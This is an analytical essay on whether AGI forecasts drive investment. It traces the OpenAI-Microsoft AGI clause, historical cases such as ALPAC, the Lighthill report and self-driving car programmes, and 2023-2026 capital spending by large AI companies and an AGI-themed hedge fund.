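An AGI clause makes a contract party's payments or rights depend on whether AGI exists. The best-known example was in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board would decide when it had built AGI, using the definition in its charter, and that Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms wouldn't cover AGI. OpenAI presented this as a way to keep AGI under the control of a nonprofit whose first duty was to humanity.

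Microsoft would therefore have lost its claim to the most valuable thing OpenAI hoped to make. The contract is equally consistent with three possible explanations for why Microsoft agreed to this: it considered AGI so remote that it was giving up almost nothing, it expected to make enough money from the earlier systems, or OpenAI refused to sign without the clause.

The clause also gave OpenAI's board a possible reason to declare AGI early, since this would free the company from a partner it no longer needed. OpenAI and Microsoft added a second test in 2023. According to The Information, OpenAI would meet it once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired later reported that the contract called this "sufficient AGI" and required Microsoft to agree that OpenAI had achieved it. A profit test is easier to check than a comparison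 with human abilities, but a company could pass it with a very popular product that fell well short of AGI, or fail it after building AGI because competition kept prices low.

In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's board would no longer decide on its own whether the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. The table shows how the terms changed.

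| Terms | Who decides that AGI exists | What AGI changes |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no rights to the AGI system |
| Added in 2023, according to press reports | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement, for "sufficient AGI" | Microsoft's access to later technology ends |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft loses access to confidential research methods if this hasn't already ended in 2030 |
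| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the revenue share is concerned | OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |

The October terms had already greatly reduced what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI reached AGI. They extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032 and included models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. In February 2026 the companies said their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it exists were unchanged. Two months later they announced the fixed payments and made Microsoft's licence to models and products, which still runs to 2032, non-exclusive. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud company.

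While the revenue share depended on AGI, a partner could use its AGI timeline to calculate the share's expected value. Suppose a partner receives a fixed payment at the end of each year for up to ten years, but the payments stop if AGI arrives. A partner who sees a 5% chance of AGI each year expects to receive about 7.6 payments in total, and one who sees a 20% chance expects about 3.6. If OpenAI offers five guaranteed payments of the same size instead, the first partner should refuse and the second should accept, so their choice would reveal something about when they expect AGI.

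Microsoft accepted a fixed end date in place of one that depended on AGI, but this doesn't show that it had come to expect AGI soon. In the same deal it accepted a cap on the payments, gave up its exclusive licence and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. It may also have wanted to avoid an argument with OpenAI and a panel of experts about what counts as AGI. Removing that uncertainty could justify concessions even if neither company had changed its timeline.

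The original clause was also a kind of safety commitment, because it promised to keep AGI from an investor. By the end of April 2026, little of that promise remained, though nobody had declared AGI. The companies had renegotiated it while arguing over money and control, so commercial pressure is a more obvious explanation than a change in forecasts.

In February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and adding the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. The Information reported that the second payment could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. Under such a condition, Amazon would have to invest more if OpenAI reached AGI, whereas Microsoft would have lost its rights under its old terms.

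The announcement didn't say who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. With $35 billion at stake, OpenAI would have a strong reason to adopt a generous definition if it alone could decide. But if the report is right, either AGI or an IPO is enough to trigger the payment, and OpenAI has much more control over the timing of an IPO. Altman has said that OpenAI won't go public in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If it does so in 2027 without having reached AGI, the AGI condition will have had no effect on the payment.

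## Missed dates before 2023 and what happened to the money

Anthropic's computing contracts run as late as 2045, so nobody will know for years whether it ordered the right amount. The dates in some older AI forecasts have already passed. Machine translation in the 1960s roughly fits the usual story, in which researchers promise too much, miss their date and lose their funding. In other cases, researchers lost funding after meeting their target or kept it after missing one.

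### Machine translation and ALPAC

On 7 January 1954, an IBM computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the demonstration, predicted that electronic translation in important areas of several languages might well be "an accomplished fact" in five years, or perhaps three, according to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954). He thought translating scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules.

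The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for most of the American research that followed. By 1964 they were worried by the lack of progress and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) (Hutchins, 2014). The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), put the government's spending over ten years at about $20 million. Hutchins (1996) thinks American research on machine translation may have received only $12 million to $13 million of this, because the total included computer equipment, linguistics and the committee's own costs.

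The researchers had built systems that worked, but not well. ALPAC cited a test in which people who read physics papers translated by an Air Force system were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editors could improve the output, but the edited translations cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators, and an average document took 109 days.

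A missed date was only part of ALPAC's case against machine translation. The committee also doubted that anyone needed it. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation of every kind, so even a perfect, free machine couldn't have saved more than that. The committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need.

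The committee's most damaging comparison was probably unfair. It printed samples from four current systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and noted that the older sentences were easier to read. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program translated only sentences chosen for it, while the later systems had to translate a general scientific text without preparation. The demonstration had helped attract funding, but comparing later systems with it made ten years of real progress look like decline.

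ALPAC's own effect on funding is harder to determine. Hutchins wrote in 1996 that it ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, but in a later history, *Machine Translation*, he wrote that it effectively ended most funding for "the next decade". Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already closed in 1962, and Harvard's had closed in 1964. Georgetown, whose system ALPAC criticised by name, had received nothing since 1963. The University of Texas project continued until 1975, and Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report, listed a small number of projects that were still active.

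The agencies kept funding machine translation for years after 1959, so they don't seem to have treated Dostert's date as a deadline. ALPAC didn't recommend giving up on computers and language either. Its chairman, John Pierce, proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year, even by the committee's high estimate.

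### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s, the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Researchers at Edinburgh also wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who had never worked on AI, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent about two months on his survey, which the council published with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

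Lighthill compared the field with the hopes people had for it around 1950 and 1960, not with a forecast for a particular date, and found that no part of it had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He thought well of some work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but thought very little of the general robotics research that was supposed to connect them. He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows much faster than the problem. A robot with ten choices at each step has a million possible six-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step plans, so faster computers don't help much.

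Respected scientists had written to Lighthill that AI might reach human-scale, all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied that it would be wise to compare past predictions with results before believing new ones, and cited ALPAC's verdict on machine translation as evidence. Both dates were still years away, but earlier disappointments had already made the new forecasts less credible to Lighthill, who was advising a funder.

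Lighthill might have reached the same conclusion even if no forecasts had been missed. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows from Lighthill's papers that the council steered him before he began, and that throughout his career he believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. General robotics would not have met that standard even if its researchers had promised nothing. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs.

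Critics attacked the way Lighthill had divided up the field. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, complained that it left no place for the work of most AI researchers, who studied how to solve problems in general, apart from any particular application or the workings of the brain. This is a strong objection, because someone who defines a subject as a bridge between two others will naturally ask what it does for them. Donald Michie, who led much of the Edinburgh research, thought Lighthill unqualified and too hasty. But the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill.

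An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and the council, lasting almost a decade. Research continued, but Britain attempted nothing large until the 1980s. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed instead that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly by sidelining Michie. He was defending himself, but advisers who reviewed the field that year still considered Edinburgh worth strengthening.

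The threat to funding may also have affected what researchers did about risk. In June 1972, a month before the date on Lighthill's survey, Michie, McCarthy and eight others met on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. They listed dangers that included losing control of complex systems, helping "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat competition between countries. Michie also gave them a questionnaire about when machines would match adult humans, with answers ranging from five to fifty years. But the group put off doing anything until AI was more capable. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) argues that they were disingenuous in saying it was too early to act, and that they were partly protecting their funding. If so, the distant date gave them an excuse to delay safety work.

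### DARPA's speech programme

In 1971 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started a five-year programme, costing about $15 million, to build a computer that understood connected speech. A group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell set a specific target for 1976. The system was supposed to accept sentences from many cooperative speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of them.

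One system, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, succeeded. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misinterpreted about 5% of its test sentences. Systems by two other contractors, BBN and SDC, correctly interpreted fewer than half of theirs, though they worked with less restricted language. Harpy was slow, but Newell's group had written the target for a much faster computer than researchers then had.

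DARPA didn't fund the researchers' next proposed programme, and its large-scale support for speech recognition resumed only in the 1980s. The agency's director, George Heilmeier, wanted research with clear military uses, and Harpy couldn't do much outside its narrow grammar. People also disagreed about whether Harpy had met the target, because Newell's group hadn't specified how restricted the language could be, and allowing fewer words at each point in a sentence could make the task much easier.

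A forecast can come true on time without securing more money. DARPA presumably wanted a machine that soldiers could talk to, and the 1976 target was only a measurable step towards it. OpenAI's research "intern" raises a similar problem, since investors may eventually ask what a milestone is worth as well as whether the company reached it.

### The Fifth Generation and its rivals

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and work began the following April. The trade ministry and a new institute called ICOT planned to develop, over ten years, computers that used many processors at once to reason with knowledge. The early plans also included conversation in ordinary language and machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The project eventually cost about 54 billion yen, or more than $400 million, and the ministry paid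 most of it.

Foreign governments reacted almost at once. British officials and researchers had attended the Tokyo conference, and the government soon appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. In 1982 the committee recommended a £350 million programme, with about £200 million from the government and the rest from industry, and ministers approved it in 1983. In the United States, computer and chip companies formed the research consortium MCC in 1982. In October 1983 DARPA published a plan for its Strategic Computing programme, in which it asked for $600 million over the first five years. Europe's ESPRIT programme followed in 1984.

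ICOT didn't present its first machines to an international audience until November 1984. By then its rivals had committed far more money than Japan would ever spend on the Fifth Generation. They did so before the project had any results, which makes it unusually good evidence that a forecast can affect investment.

It is less clear how much of the money depended on the forecast. Japanese companies had already taken a large share of the memory chip market after an earlier, successful government project, so their competitors had reasons to fear them that were unrelated to intelligent machines. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had wanted a larger programme before the Japanese plan became useful for selling it to Congress. British researchers had also been waiting for a chance to recover from the Lighthill report. The forecast probably brought these budgets forward and made them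 larger, but some version of each programme might have happened without it.

It also mattered that the forecast came from a competitor. Lighthill was suspicious of British researchers who predicted human-scale intelligence for the 1980s, but ministers saw a threat when the Japanese government put its own money behind a less ambitious prediction. Like the chip buyer in the opening example, they could act on the forecast without thinking it likely to come true, if only as insurance against a rival.

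By 1992 ICOT had built parallel computers with hundreds of processors, and the fastest could perform more than 100 million logical steps a second, near the bottom of the range ICOT had aimed for. But few companies wanted them. Ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper, and the conversation and translation systems in the early plans hadn't appeared. The ministry gave ICOT's software away. Many people outside Japan called the project a failure. Its defenders replied that it had trained a generation of researchers and that the press had confused long-term hopes with its actual goals.

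The ministry still paid for the full ten years and a brief follow-up, and in 1992 it began another ten-year computing programme. The rival American and British programmes lost funding. DARPA's new computing chief, Jack Schwartz, cut its AI spending sharply from 1987, and the agency gave up its robot land vehicle soon afterwards. Britain replaced the Alvey programme with a much smaller one. Companies that sold specialised AI computers collapsed at about the same time, largely because customers could buy cheaper general-purpose workstations.

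Historians usually call this the second AI winter; they associate the first with the Lighthill report and DARPA's cuts in the 1970s. Funding fell unevenly, despite the name. American speech recognition got new money in the 1980s, and Japan was still paying ICOT while DARPA was cutting. Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky had warned of a winter at a conference in 1984, when money was still plentiful.

### Self-driving cars

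In the mid-2010s, many companies expected to have driverless cars by about 2020. Uber agreed in 2017 to buy up to 24,000 Volvos that it could convert into self-driving cars, with the purchases to be made between 2019 and 2021. Ford promised cars without steering wheels or pedals for a ride service in 2021. Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016, planned to launch a robotaxi service in 2019. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said in 2018 that the cars it was ordering from Jaguar could provide a million trips a day in 2020. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

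All five missed their dates, but their funding went in different directions.

Uber's self-driving unit continued to receive money for a time after both a fatal crash and the missed date. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators blamed the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, and found that Uber's weak safety culture had contributed. A year later, Toyota, Denso and SoftBank invested $1 billion in the unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to a start-up called Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The pandemic had reduced demand for Uber's rides, and the company was trying to convince shareholders that it could make a profit.

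Ford gives the clearest evidence that a longer timeline can stop investment. It promised $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen later invested too. In October 2022 Ford wrote down its stake by $2.7 billion, and Argo closed. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off", and moved the company's effort to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. But Argo had also failed to attract new investors, so Ford would have had to pay more of the cost even if its forecast hadn't changed.

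In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had withheld part of the video, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. General Motors kept funding Cruise until December 2024, by which time it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business as its reasons for stopping.

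Much of that competition came from Waymo, which had carried paying passengers around Phoenix without a driver since 2020, though far fewer than a million a day. It raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, less than two months before General Motors gave up. By the spring of 2025 it provided more than 250,000 paid trips a week.

After a missed date, a funder should compare the cost of finishing the project with what it will be worth. Suppose a robotaxi project costs $2 billion a year and will be worth $20 billion once it works. Its owner expected it to take five years, and five years have passed. If it now seems to need another five, finishing will cost $10 billion and the owner should continue, but if it seems to need another twelve, finishing will cost $24 billion and the owner should stop. The missed date and the $10 billion already spent are the same in both cases, so neither needs to affect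 the decision. Waymo could show its investors cars that worked in one city after another, which made a short remaining time much easier to believe.

Tesla's investors didn't need to make that calculation, because the company also sold ordinary cars. Ten days after Musk's robotaxi prediction, Tesla announced that it was raising more than $2 billion, and he reportedly told investors on a call that self-driving would make it a $500 billion company. The million robotaxis didn't appear in 2020, but that year Tesla made its first annual profit and its share price rose about eightfold. It began a small robotaxi service in Austin only in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Like Tesla, today's AI companies earn money from existing products while promising something much more valuable, so investors who stop believing the predicted date may still have a reason to stay invested.

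### What went with the cuts

The table compares the cases by who controlled the money and what happened to it.

| Case | Date or target | Met? | Main source of money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1957–59 | No | Three US agencies | Most projects ended between 1962 and 1975 |
| British AI | No single date | Disappointed general hopes | One research council | Little new money for almost a decade |
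| DARPA speech programme | 1976 | Yes, by one system | One US agency | No immediate successor |
| Fifth Generation | 1992 | In part | One Japanese ministry | Ran its full term |
| Uber | 2019–21 | No | Uber and outside investors | Given up in 2020 |
| Argo AI | 2021 | No | Ford and Volkswagen | Closed in 2022 |
| Cruise | 2019 | No | General Motors and outside investors | Robotaxi funding ended in 2024 |
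| Waymo | 2020 | No | Alphabet and outside investors | Expanded |
| Tesla | 2020 | No | Car sales and many shareholders | Share price rose |

Having a single public funder made sudden cuts easier, since one decision could affect a whole field. But Japan's Fifth Generation project also had a single public funder, and it continued despite disappointing results. A ministry that has publicly promised ten years of support may find stopping early more embarrassing than a poor result.

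Formal reviews probably did less harm to funding than it appears. ALPAC and Lighthill both came before long periods of low funding, but funders had ordered each review because they were already worried, and some of the money had gone before ALPAC met. A review can still give officials a respectable reason to do what they wanted to do, and its reputation can discourage other funders for years.

Accidents don't explain well which self-driving projects lost funding. Uber raised $1 billion after a death, General Motors kept funding Cruise for more than a year after an accident, and Argo closed without a comparable one.

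Lack of revenue is the most consistent feature of the projects that lost their funding, though ICOT and the early Waymo also had little revenue. Revenue matters most when outside money becomes scarce. A company with sales can then shrink its project and wait, while a research group that depends on grants has to persuade somebody to fund it again. Waymo instead had a very rich owner and visible progress, and it is hard to tell from one company which mattered more.

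These cases are also a poor sample. ALPAC and Lighthill are famous because large cuts followed them, and people rarely write histories of programmes that finished two years late and kept their budgets. Suppose 100 technology programmes miss their dates and 20 of them lose their funding. If historians write about 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the other 80, three-quarters of the programmes in the books will have lost their funding, compared with one-fifth of all those that missed their dates.

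The same bias can make a harmless feature look like a cause. Suppose 16 of the 20 programmes that lost their money had a single funder, and so did 64 of the 80 that survived. The proportion is 80% in both groups, so having a single funder doesn't explain the losses, but someone who looked only at the failures might think it did. Adding Waymo and Tesla helps a little, but they are famous too, and anyone choosing them already knows how they turned out. A fairer test would start from a list of dated promises compiled before the dates arrived, and trace what happened to the money behind each one.

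## How spending changed when forecasts moved, 2023 to 2026

The current AI boom allows something closer to that test, because the largest companies announce their spending plans in advance and forecasters date their revisions. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on capital expenditure in 2023 and $250 billion in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

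The table sets their spending beside the main changes in public AGI forecasts.

| Period | AGI forecasts | Capex of the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI researchers' median for human-level machines moves 13 years earlier, to 2047 | About $150 billion |
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in June that AGI by 2027 is plausible | About $250 billion |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* appears in April, but several forecasters give later dates in the second half of the year | About $410 billion |
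| Start of 2026 | No major change | At least $640 billion planned for 2026 |
| April 2026 | The AI Futures Project moves its dates earlier | About $725 billion planned |
| July and August 2026 | The AI Futures Project moves its dates slightly earlier again | $720–745 billion planned |
| October 2026 | No major change | $720–740 billion planned |
| November 2026 | The AI Futures Project moves its dates sharply earlier | No new plans yet |

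### When forecasts and spending moved apart

Forecasters became more cautious in the second half of 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, was a smaller advance than many people had hoped. In October Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, said AGI was about a decade away, and in December the AI Futures Project published its later forecast dates. A few weeks later, the four companies announced plans to spend at least 56% more in 2026 than in 2025.

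This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the first causal claim, that companies' spending follows the median date in public forecasts. A weaker version could still be true if spending responds slowly. Companies order chips a year or more ahead, so they decided much of their early 2026 spending when forecasts were still getting earlier. But the later dates should then have slowed spending towards the end of 2026. Instead, spending set a record in the third quarter, and the companies expect to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks their total is likely to reach $1 trillion.

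A better defence is that the new dates weren't late enough to matter. Alphabet says its servers generally have useful lives of six years, so one it installed in January 2026 should last until early 2032. Lifland's new median for the Automated Coder was also early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was more than two years earlier. A company that accepted either forecast could still expect at least an even chance that the capability would arrive while it owned the server, though the server would be worth less by then.

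The later changes are hard to interpret. Spending plans rose in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, but the companies also reported their first-quarter results at that time, and demand for AI was growing quickly. The small fall in October came from Microsoft, which cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Such delays limit how much a company can change its spending in response to a new forecast.

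Revenue best explains the spending at Amazon and Alphabet. Fitzgerald counted how often each company mentioned superintelligence when reporting its results, and found no mentions by either. Amazon justified its plans with customer demand, and said its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Executives may choose the reasons investors most want to hear, but growth that fast could explain the spending by itself.

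### Meta's early bet

Meta has no comparable cloud business, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has cited timelines to explain its spending. In October 2025 he told analysts that people's timelines for superintelligence varied, and that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases (Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Forecasts Bigger Capital Costs Next Year*). If superintelligence took longer, he said, Meta would use the extra computing power in its existing business, and in the worst case it would slow construction for a while.

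This is unusually direct evidence that timelines affect capex. It also suggests why the cautious forecasts of 2025 had so little effect, since Zuckerberg was planning for the early end of the range, not the middle. But he was speaking to investors who wanted a justification for higher costs, and Meta was trying to catch up with rivals after a late start.

A shorter-term forecast at Meta soon proved wrong. Zuckerberg later told employees that executives were "super optimistic" about coding agents such as Claude Code when they began planning a reorganisation in January and February 2026. His top people worried that Meta wouldn't adapt quickly enough. In May the company laid off about 10% of its workforce, or roughly 8,000 people, and moved about 7,000 others to teams working on AI.

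Zuckerberg admitted in a June memo that Meta had made mistakes. He wrote that the company had created new roles, which let it shrink its teams knowing that it "could transfer some people back" if it had cut too far (Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). At an internal meeting on 2 July, he said that agents' progress over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Executives had also miscalculated the timing of the changes, according to Reuters' *AI agent tech progressing slower than expected, says Mark Zuckerberg*, which drew on a recording of the meeting. Zuckerberg expected Meta to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months.

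The reorganisation is good evidence that a capability forecast can change a company's decisions, because Zuckerberg described what Meta's executives had believed when they planned it. He had a reason to describe it that way, since employees may forgive excessive optimism more easily than cost-cutting. Reuters reported that the reorganisation was also meant to help fund AI infrastructure. But if each of the 8,000 jobs cost Meta $500,000 a year, cutting them would save $4 billion a year, less than 3% of the maximum of $145 billion it planned to spend on infrastructure. The forecast therefore explains the reorganisation better than the need for money, though fear of falling behind made executives readier to act on the forecast.

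The disappointment didn't reduce Meta's capex. The company had raised the top of its range from $135 billion to $145 billion in April, before the meeting, and kept it there after it. In October it raised the bottom from $130 billion to $135 billion. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said its new AI assistant, Muse, needed so much computing power that serving more users would require significant investment (Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026)). She also expected Meta to make its computing more than ten times as efficient within a year.

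It is still unclear whether Zuckerberg's revised forecast was right. Meta (2026) reported revenue growth of 26% for the third quarter, the same rate as a year earlier. People downloaded Muse 10.9 million times in its first 40 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Jumps 3% After-Hours After Q3 Revenue Beats Expectations*, but that doesn't show whether agents are doing the work of the people who left. Meta had 66,775 employees at the end of September, nearly 12,000 fewer than a year earlier. The layoffs alone don't explain a fall that large, so Meta evidently didn't refill most of the jobs when agents fell short of its expectations.

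The same optimism affected jobs much more than chips. A delay of a few months matters a great deal to a manager who expected agents to take over a team's work in May, but very little to the owner of a server that lasts six years. Meta could also use its data centres to serve Muse or improve its advertising. Competition and Muse's need for computing power seem to explain the steady capex better than any change in Meta's expectations for agents.

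### OpenAI's changing compute plans

OpenAI has changed its spending plans much more than Meta has. In late October 2025, Altman said he would eventually like the company to add a gigawatt of computing capacity every week. Reuters put the price at more than $40 billion per gigawatt at the time, so this would cost over $2 trillion a year. Soon afterwards, he gave a more definite figure of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years.

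In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and presented this as a cut from its earlier plan, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The cut was smaller than it looks because the two plans covered different periods. The earlier plan averages $175 billion a year. The newer one averages $120 billion if it covers five years, but it leaves out the early 2030s, when a growing company would probably spend the most.

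By July OpenAI was reportedly raising its planned compute spending again, from $600 billion to $750 billion. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, wrote that the increase was meant to give OpenAI's models an edge as companies competed intensely for computing power. A private presentation prepared that month for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure costs at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan warns that this may include items the February figure left out, so part of the increase may not be real. In September the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足* (2026), reported the $750 billion figure and attributed it to a severe shortage of computing power. To get more, OpenAI had signed up for six gigawatts of data centre capacity from Oracle and extended its Amazon contract to eight years, for a total of $138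 billion.

None of these reasons involves a date for AGI. OpenAI has kept its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher since announcing it in October 2025, so changes in the target can't explain changes in the compute plan. The company may have privately become more or less confident of meeting it. But competition and short supply are simpler explanations for the increases, and the February cut looks like an attempt to reassure investors.

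The plans do depend on a revenue forecast. The July presentation assumed that revenue would grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. OpenAI now expects $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Someone could believe these numbers because they expect AGI, or because they expect many more businesses to pay for existing tools.

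Investors have recently been harder to persuade. In late October, after weak results from several technology companies, OpenAI had commitments of only about $11 billion for a funding round in which it sought $30 billion, Инк reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI then lowered its goal to $20 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Those figures hadn't changed by 1 December, more than three weeks after METR's findings on Anthropic and the sharply earlier AGI forecasts that followed (Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*). The earlier forecasts evidently didn't bring investors back quickly, though three weeks is little time to renegotiate a round of that size.

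### A hedge fund built on a forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner raised money from an AGI forecast more directly than anyone else in this period. In June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. According to a New Yorker profile quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), the essay also predicted that annual spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027, and that AI would hurt traditional software companies. That November he opened a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, with a little over $100 million.

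The fund began 2026 with slightly more than $4 billion, according to its letter to investors, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026). A German stock market site reports a 2025 return of 193% after fees (*Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026)), which would have turned the original $100 million into less than $300 million. Most of the growth must therefore have come from new investors and the profits on their money. These investors were probably responding to the fund's results as well as to the essay, so the first $100 million is the better measure of what the forecast raised by itself.

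The fund then grew almost tenfold in six months, to roughly $40 billion. About 90% of that increase was profit, which leaves about $3.6 billion of new money. That is less than 1% of what the four large companies planned to spend on capex in 2026. Much of it also never paid for data centres, because when a fund buys existing shares in a chipmaker, the money goes to the seller. The chipmaker benefits only if a higher share price later helps it raise money.

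In July 2026 Aschenbrenner's fund lost 67% of its value, though nothing had happened to make AGI by 2027 much less likely. Memory chip shares fell sharply that month, while the software companies he had bet against rose. For every $100 of its investors' money, the fund held $160 of shares it expected to rise and had bet $100 on other shares falling. If the first group fell by 30% and the second rose by 20%, a fund with those positions would lose $48 on the first and $20 on the second, or $68 of every $100 invested. To stay in business, the fund sold about $16 billion of shares in a single trade, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*. Press reports named Ken Griffin's firm Citadel as the buyer.

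The fund's filing with American regulators for 30 September lists a much smaller public share portfolio. The largest holding was $441 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power (Business Standard, *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, 2026). Holdings in four other companies totalled about $92 million. The fund also held options on several suppliers of AI hardware and power. Most of its remaining $10 billion or so was in private investments, which the filing doesn't cover.

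The losses did not make Aschenbrenner's forecasts more cautious. In his letter of 24 November, he predicts "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026)). He also predicts that Claude will automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027. Anthropic is one of the fund's largest investments, and Aschenbrenner's wife is chief of staff to Amodei. He has blamed the loss on how he built the fund, not on his view of AI, which is a reasonable but incomplete explanation. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September (IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026)).

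SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50% after the letter circulated, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. The letter's forecast may have led investors to buy within days, but the letter also recommended the company by name, and buyers may have wanted to own whatever a famous investor owned. The shares had also lost 58% in October, so a 50% rise would still leave them more than a third below their price before that fall.

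### Could anything less than AGI pay for the data centres?

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing in 2025, which included data centres using 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. In his view, the chance of AGI implied by spending was rising while the chance implied by scientists' reasoning was falling.

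Sequoia, Cahn's firm, has invested in OpenAI and would benefit if AI succeeded. It also backs start-ups that buy computing power, which a glut would make cheaper. Cahn is therefore not a neutral observer, but his interests are mixed.

Some of Cahn's evidence for the change in forecasts is weak. He cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that one method of training models had run its course, but that is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. He also cites "The Gentle Singularity", an essay in which Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started. Karpathy's move to "a decade of agents" is much stronger evidence, as is the AI Futures Project's revision a few months later.

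The claim that only AGI would be enough depends on how much companies build. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would cost $4 trillion. Suppose that, as at Alphabet, 65% goes on servers and networking equipment that last six years, and that the buildings and everything else last twenty. Together they would lose about $500 billion in value each year, before paying for electricity or staff. For 250 gigawatts, the yearly loss would be about $1.26 trillion.

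When Cahn wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $17 billion. In the second quarter of 2026 they took in $18.3 billion, or about $73 billion a year. This more than fourfold growth in about a year is the strongest reply to Cahn. Another year of such growth would bring their revenue above $300 billion, and a second would take it past $1.3 trillion. They wouldn't need AGI, in the ordinary sense of the word, to earn that much. One reader of Cahn's essay put the world's wage bill at about $55 trillion a year, and $1.3 trillion is less than 3% of that.

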